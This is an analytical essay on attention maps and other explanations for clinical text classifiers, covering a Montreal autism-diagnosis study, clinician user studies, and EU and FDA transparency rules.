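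Sorting sentences by criterion introduces errors of its own. Leroy and colleagues trained BioBERT, an encoder for biomedical text, for this task on American records that human reviewers had labelled sentence by sentence. In their combined data, it found only 54 per cent of the relevant sentences, and 69 per cent of the labels it assigned were correct. It found 71 per cent of the sentences on nonverbal communication but 29 per cent of those on intense interests. The errors don't obviously favour repetitive behaviour over social difficulties, but they suggest that an automatic comparison with the criteria could easily misplace many sentences if it didn't have thousands of labelled examples to learn from.

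### From the classifier's cues to the clinicians' reasons

Even if the ranking is exactly right about the classifier, the classifier's task was different from the clinicians'. Its task was to separate two groups of referred children, and a feature that both groups share can't separate them, however important it is.

Many children come to an autism clinic because they have trouble with other people. The numbers in this table are invented, except that the ratio for flapping matches the word count.

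| Feature | Autism diagnosis | Referred, autism ruled out | Ordinary schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble relating to other children | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| Hand flapping | 21.5% | 1% | 1% |

Among the 1,080 children in the clinic, about 41 per cent of those with social trouble would have autism, barely more than the 40 per cent among everyone referred. Among those who flap, the figure would be 93 per cent. A classifier trained on these children would therefore rely mainly on flapping and very little on social trouble. If it were trained on autistic children and ordinary schoolchildren instead, social trouble would be nearly as telling as flapping, because it would be 19 times as common in the autistic children as in the schoolchildren. It would also be much more useful, because it would identify 95 per cent of the autistic children, while flapping would identify only about a fifth.

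The team's result fits this explanation. McGill University's *AI analysis of healthcare records reveals key factors in autism diagnosis* (2025) describes the social criteria as not highly specific, meaning that they weren't found much more often in diagnosed people than in people whom clinicians had determined not to be autistic. UQAM's *LLMs as Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (2024), a description of an earlier talk about the work, says the task was to distinguish confirmed from suspected cases. Neither statement implies that social difficulties were rare in the diagnosed group or that clinicians ignored them.

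A classifier could also make a clinician appear to depart from the DSM-5 even when the clinician follows it exactly. Suppose every child referred to a clinic meets all three social criteria. Each diagnosis then depends only on whether the child also has at least two of the four repetitive or sensory features, so only those features would predict the diagnosis in a classifier trained on the clinician's reports.

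Danilo Bzdok, one of the study's two senior authors, told IVADO that "the degree of importance is inverted". He added that the team doesn't consider the social factor irrelevant. But the DSM-5 doesn't assign weights to the two domains, so a study can't invert them. IVADO's article calls the repetitive domain "secondary" in the DSM-5, but the DSM-5 requires it for a diagnosis.

American records show that clinicians write a lot about social behaviour. In the 800 cases that Leroy and colleagues used, reviewers linked 9,514 sentences to a DSM-5 criterion, and 51 per cent of these were about the three social criteria. The count includes children without autism, and the records come from Arizona rather than Montreal. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that social difficulties play little part in assessments.

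A classifier can also rely on clues that clinicians don't use as reasons for a diagnosis. Leroy and colleagues trained a second BioBERT model using only each case's diagnosis, which they copied to every sentence. It wrongly labelled "He is here for evaluation of possible autism" and "In special preschool since age 3" as signs of autism. Their other model, which linked behaviours to criteria and then applied the DSM-5 rule, had a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, compared with 90 and 96 for the model trained on diagnoses alone. The top sentences in the Montreal ranking avoid this particular problem because they describe behaviour.

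Even when a child did show a behaviour, the clinician may have recorded it because they already suspected autism. Laurent Mottron, the other senior author, says that everyone flaps their hands but that experts recognise one kind of flapping as more autistic. If so, a clinician may write "flapping" only for that kind. The word would then partly record the clinician's earlier judgement, perhaps based on the child's whole manner, and would predict a diagnosis better than the movement itself does.

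Mila says that the team's expert collaborators at the Université de Montréal later confirmed the findings, drawing on decades of experience. Mottron, who has made more than 3,000 diagnoses, is one of the university's experts and a senior author of the study. Agreement from inside the team helps check that the sentences make clinical sense, but it can't replace an outside test. It also measures plausibility, as the physicians' ratings of CAML's snippets did.

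An experiment with clinicians would show what they depend on better than a classifier trained on their reports, which can only suggest it. Mottron points out that clinicians can say how certain they are of a diagnosis. One could ask some clinicians for their certainty after reading a full report, and ask similar clinicians after reading the same report without the sentence on flapping or without one on social behaviour. The drop in certainty would measure how much clinicians depend on the missing sentence.

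### Evidence that doesn't use attention

Other studies of diagnosis support part of the Montreal finding. *Subdimensions of social‐communication behavior in autism* compared autistic people with people who had conditions that clinicians may confuse with autism. Repetitive behaviours were the strongest predictor of an autism diagnosis in that sample. The researchers described repetitive behaviours, combined with impairments in basic social communication, as cardinal features. They saw no conflict with the DSM-5, which already requires repetitive behaviours for a diagnosis.

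Only some repetitive features separate autism from ADHD, so "repetitive over social" is too simple a summary. *Parent-reported and clinician-observed autism spectrum disorder (ASD) symptoms in children* compared children with autism and children with ADHD on two standard instruments, one based on observing the child and one on interviewing the parents. Observers noted stereotyped or idiosyncratic phrases in 71 per cent of the autistic children and 31 per cent of those with ADHD. They also recorded hand and finger mannerisms significantly more often in the autistic children. But no item on routines and sameness differed between the groups, and for intense interests only the observation item did.

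Expert opinion partly conflicts with this. In *Utility of lay and clinical narratives for transparent autism diagnosis*, Leroy, Nimbarte and colleagues (2026) asked two clinical experts to rate groups of behaviour descriptions on a four-point scale, including on whether the examples represent autism rather than other neurodevelopmental conditions. Examples of poor social reciprocity and nonverbal communication scored highest on every question. Intense interests and sensory reactions scored lower.

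Two experts trained in the DSM-5 could be expected to favour its social criteria, and they rated written examples without knowing which ones distinguished children diagnosed with autism from other children in a clinic. I would trust the comparisons of real patients more as evidence of what predicts a diagnosis, though the experts' ratings are at least direct evidence of what clinicians think they rely on.

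### From the clinicians' reasons to the definition of autism

The researchers want the diagnostic criteria reconsidered. McGill's statement gives reasons that don't depend on the language model: assessing social behaviour takes longer and is less precise. It also says that the heavy weight on social criteria may have contributed to the rise in diagnoses. Mottron gives the example of a child with severe ADHD whose impulsiveness drives other children away. Standard evaluations record the isolation but not its cause, so the child can look autistic.

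This is a reasonable argument for assessing social difficulties more carefully, or for giving more weight to features that distinguish autism from ADHD, but it doesn't show that the most distinguishing features should define either condition. IVADO's article reports that 20 per cent of autistic children have an intense interest in letters and numbers by 30 months, compared with 3 per cent of a non-autistic group. This interest is a useful sign, but a definition that required it would exclude four out of five of the autistic children.

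The reasoning is also circular. The classifier was trained on clinicians' diagnoses, and most clinicians learned to diagnose under some version of the official criteria. If they diagnose too many children, or the wrong ones, the model will reproduce those errors, so its success at predicting their decisions can't show that the decisions were right.

In *Autism spectrum disorder* (2026), Uta Frith, a psychologist who has studied autism since 1966, is surprised by how much faith people place in clinicians' ability to diagnose such conditions. She cites a Swedish study in which the share of autism cases with intellectual disability fell from 55.8 per cent in 2001 to 6.7 per cent in 2020. Even if autism itself had not changed, a classifier trained on the 2001 diagnoses might well put its highest attention weights on different sentences from one trained on the 2020 diagnoses.

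Frith shares Mottron's worry about overdiagnosis but not his remedy. She still defines autism by social and nonsocial features together, and wants more careful observation and a narrower spectrum. She also argues that people diagnosed in adolescence or adulthood, many of them women, may belong to a separate group. The Montreal sample provides little evidence about them because it had an average age of 7 and included only about 227 female participants. According to BBC Science Focus' *We may be getting a key sign of autism all wrong* (2025), the study didn't distinguish between male and female patients.

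Stanley told the magazine that the team had not simply wanted to build an autism detector or replace clinicians, and that the work might encourage a "re-weighting" of the criteria. In 2025 Mottron described data-based revision as a complement to expert panels. IVADO's 2026 article describes a bolder long-term goal of replacing committee debate with data. Better data for that purpose would go beyond the clinicians' own verdicts and include, for example, how the children develop over the following years and which kinds of support help them.

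For now, Bzdok doesn't ask clinicians to diagnose differently. He told IVADO that they "must continue following the official criteria".

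## Whether attention displays help clinicians judge a prediction

The Montreal team used attention to learn about diagnosis in general, but a clinician who sees an attention map in a hospital has to decide whether to accept one prediction about one patient. Researchers have measured the value of such displays in different ways. They can ask whether clinicians like a display, make better decisions with it, or reject more of the model's wrong predictions.

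Readers can like an attention map that is plausible but unfaithful, even when it makes errors harder to spot. In the earlier example, the false pneumonia prediction depended on azithromycin, but the display highlighted the cough.

Clinicians can also make better decisions overall without catching more of the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier answers yes or no and is right about 90 of 100 patients. A convincing display might lead clinicians to accept more of its predictions, right or wrong, as in this table of invented numbers.

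| | Prediction alone | Prediction with a convincing display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 76 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right decisions | 83 | 88 |

With the display, clinicians make five more correct decisions per 100 patients, but they miss eight of the classifier's ten errors instead of three. This would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But clinicians would make even more correct decisions, 90 per 100, if they always followed the classifier, so the display has mostly just made them more likely to follow it.

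### Attention on research abstracts

Carvallo and colleagues tested attention displays on medical readers in 2025. Their browser extension works inside Epistemonikos, a database that physicians use to find research evidence. The readers sorted articles into systematic reviews, broad syntheses, randomised trials, non-randomised trials and articles to exclude.

The team trained three encoders on 399,737 documents and chose XLNet, which had an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for BERT and 0.84 for BioBERT. The display showed attention averaged over the last layer's heads, as is usual. Five medical experts from different specialties labelled 200 articles each. They saw the abstracts either as plain text or with attention shown by background colour, text brightness or the length of a bar under each word. After each article, they rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's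 predicted probability had been, from 1 to 5.

The table gives the average ratings of the highlighted words. A dash means that the paper doesn't state the number.

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

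All of these averages are below the middle of the scale. The experts rated the predicted probability above 4 for every type of article, whichever format they saw. Carvallo and colleagues concluded that the experts didn't find attention particularly helpful, and that its perceived value depended on the format and the type of article.

The bars did worst, which conflicts with the visual design principle that people judge lengths more accurately than shades. But a reader skimming an abstract for important words has little use for the exact difference between two weights, and a row of bars under the text interferes with reading.

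The experts also filled in NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Their average score for mental demand was 37 with background colour and 46 with plain text. Frustration was lowest with plain text, at 28, and highest with bars, at 49. The experts rated their performance highest with plain text. With only five people and widely varying scores, these differences are weak evidence. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that the experts may simply have been used to the plain display.

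The paper doesn't compare how accurately or quickly the experts labelled articles in each format, so its results show only how much they liked each one. The study also couldn't have shown much about whether the displays help experts catch errors, because XLNet would have misclassified only about six of each expert's 200 articles if the articles resembled the test set. In a second phase, the experts could choose a format or switch the highlights off. Their choices would have been a good test of what they really thought of the displays, but the paper doesn't report them.

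The texts were research abstracts rather than patient records. Abstracts are short and often name the study design, so an expert hardly needs help finding the words "randomised" or "systematic review". Highlights might be more useful in a discharge summary of several thousand words, but they might also do more harm, because a busy physician is less likely to read the unhighlighted parts.

### Highlighted words and written summaries

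Carvallo and colleagues did not compare attention with another explanation method, so their experts may have disliked highlighted words in general, not just those based on attention. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similarly low ratings for highlights based on SHAP.

CHiRPE predicts from a transcribed interview whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. The software divides the interview into parts covering 15 groups of symptoms, and Mistral-7B summarises each part in the third person. A BERT model then classifies each part, and the majority classification becomes the prediction. The data were 943 interviews with 581 people aged 12 to 30. Three versions of the classifier were more than 90 per cent accurate, although answering "high risk" for everyone would have been about 84 per cent accurate.

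Twenty-eight clinical experts, including psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants, rated how interpretable they found seven formats, with 5 as the best rating. All seven formats start from SHAP scores.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Words highlighted in the text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom groups | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
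| One written narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |

The experts clearly preferred sentences and narratives to single words. The differences among the last four formats were not statistically significant, so little can be concluded from the chart with a narrative ranking first.

The narratives also reflect the classifier's calculation less directly than the highlighted words do. SHAP picks out an influential part of the interview, and another language model, Qwen3-4B, writes a paragraph about it and adds a quotation from the transcript. The classifier never received that quotation, because its input was Mistral's summary. An automatic check found that 6.76 per cent of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source.

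The format that shows the most influential sentences avoids most of this. It displays text that the classifier actually received, and its rating was only 0.07 below that of the top-rated format. Developers may therefore not have to choose between an explanation that clinicians like and one that is faithful to the model.

The questionnaire may have encouraged high ratings. In it, Fong and colleagues told the experts that CHiRPE was more than 90 per cent accurate, called this "very exciting", and asked which style of communication they preferred. This wording can't explain why the experts rated some formats far above others, but the team had developed the better-rated formats with clinicians and presented them as its own designs. Five people also rated how well each format matched clinical reasoning, with similar results. The team didn't ask anyone to make a diagnosis or find a wrong prediction.

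### An experiment that measured decisions

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied doctors' diagnoses as well as their preferences. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases in free text, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each consisted of a short description and one or two scans.

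The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A control group of 24 worked without a language model. The other three groups each received GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 people), a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons (30), or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (23).

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
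|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the lower one is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct even though its diagnosis was wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists most. It beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). However, the three groups found GPT-4's support about equally helpful, so their opinions would not have identified the most effective format.

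Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this, and the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high as with the single diagnosis. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 per cent with the list and 89.6 per cent with the single diagnosis, compared with 77.6 per cent in the control group. This is a strict test, because it excludes the cases in which the format made the most difference to GPT-4.

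When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, step-by-step reasoning still beat the control group by 15.1 points, but its advantage over the other two formats was no longer statistically significant. These adjusted results are hard to interpret because the paper prints identical figures for two different comparisons.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. This is true compared with the list, but not compared with the single diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation. Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 per cent of the time with the single diagnosis. The difference was clearer when GPT-4 was right. Radiologists agreed with it 91 to 94 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81 to 90 per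 cent with the single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made them more likely to accept correct advice but no more likely to reject wrong advice.

There is little evidence on errors, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in five when it gave a single diagnosis. The radiologists also didn't record their own diagnosis before they read GPT-4's, so some of those who gave the same wrong answer might have made that mistake anyway.

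### What this means for attention maps

The radiology experiment didn't test attention, and the benefit it found may not carry over to attention maps. If GPT-4 writes that a lesion contains fat, a radiologist can check the scan, even if the sentence misdescribes how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. An attention map contains no statement to check. It may colour the word "cough", but that word is in the note whether or not the patient has pneumonia, and colouring it doesn't affect whether the note is true.

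A clinician could still spot an error when the map highlights something absurd, such as a signature. But doctors found most of the highlights relevant even for ProtoPatient's false alarms, so many errors would lack this sign. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Clinicians who rarely see a wrong prediction may check less carefully, so they could be more likely to miss the errors that remain.

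An experiment on attention maps could use real discharge summaries and include many wrong predictions. Clinicians would record their own diagnosis first, then see the prediction in one of four ways: alone, with an attention map, with the words whose removal changes the prediction most, or with random medical terms highlighted. If clinicians with the attention map rejected no more wrong predictions than those with random terms, then the map, even if they liked it, would not be helping them catch errors.

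### The European Union's transparency rules

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device. A classifier that suggests diagnoses could easily fall into this group, but one that only assigns billing codes probably would not, because its purpose is administrative.

The Act's main transparency duty is in the European Commission's current text of *Article 13*. Developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, such as hospitals, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply complete, correct and clear instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the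 system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". The instructions must also describe the measures that let people oversee the system, including any technical help with interpreting its output.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. A system already on the market before its date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In 2029, a hospital could therefore still be using an older classifier that never had to meet Article 13.

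The rules for medical devices may change again before then. Team-NB, an association of bodies that assess medical devices, notes that the Act's requirements currently apply to these products directly. But the 2026 regulation allows the Commission to limit duties that the device rules already cover equally well, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the primary framework. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026.

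Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an attention map. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that the Act prescribes no particular method, such as heatmaps or SHAP. An attention map alone wouldn't satisfy Article 13, because it doesn't show the system's accuracy, its risks or which patients it suits.

A developer could offer an attention map as part of the information that explains the output, but the instructions would then have to describe the map correctly. They could correctly say that the highlighted words received the most attention in the last layer, but this tells a physician little. A claim that those words are the reason for the prediction would be useful if true, but the developer would need something like a removal test to support it. Making that claim without testing it could arguably breach the developer's duty to give correct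 information.

### The American test of independent review

Under a 2016 US law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law. Software that fails a condition generally remains a device under the FDA's oversight.

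The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, which can include discharge summaries. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

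For this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what input it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The FDA says it also helps if a clinician can clearly understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

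One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It shows which practice guidelines it follows, how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and whether any expected information was missing. A physician can compare each criterion with the record and disagree.

An attention map highlights words in the patient's record, which may help a physician find relevant passages, but it doesn't show what rule connected those words to the diagnosis, or even whether they counted for or against it. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B has no list of criteria to display. The section scores from CALM, the additive classifier, would come closer to such a list.

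An unfaithful map can also defeat the purpose of the review, because the physician would be checking words that the prediction didn't depend on.

A classifier might still meet the condition without a map if it had good documentation and a clear account of the patient's data. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. A classifier that reads notes to warn of sepsis in the next few hours would therefore probably remain a device, whatever display it used.

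The FDA notes that developers may need usability tests to check whether their software allows independent review. For an attention map, such a test should compare how many wrong predictions clinicians reject with and without the map. Asking clinicians how helpful they find the colours would be a poor substitute, because the radiologists rated three formats about equally but made better diagnoses with one of them.
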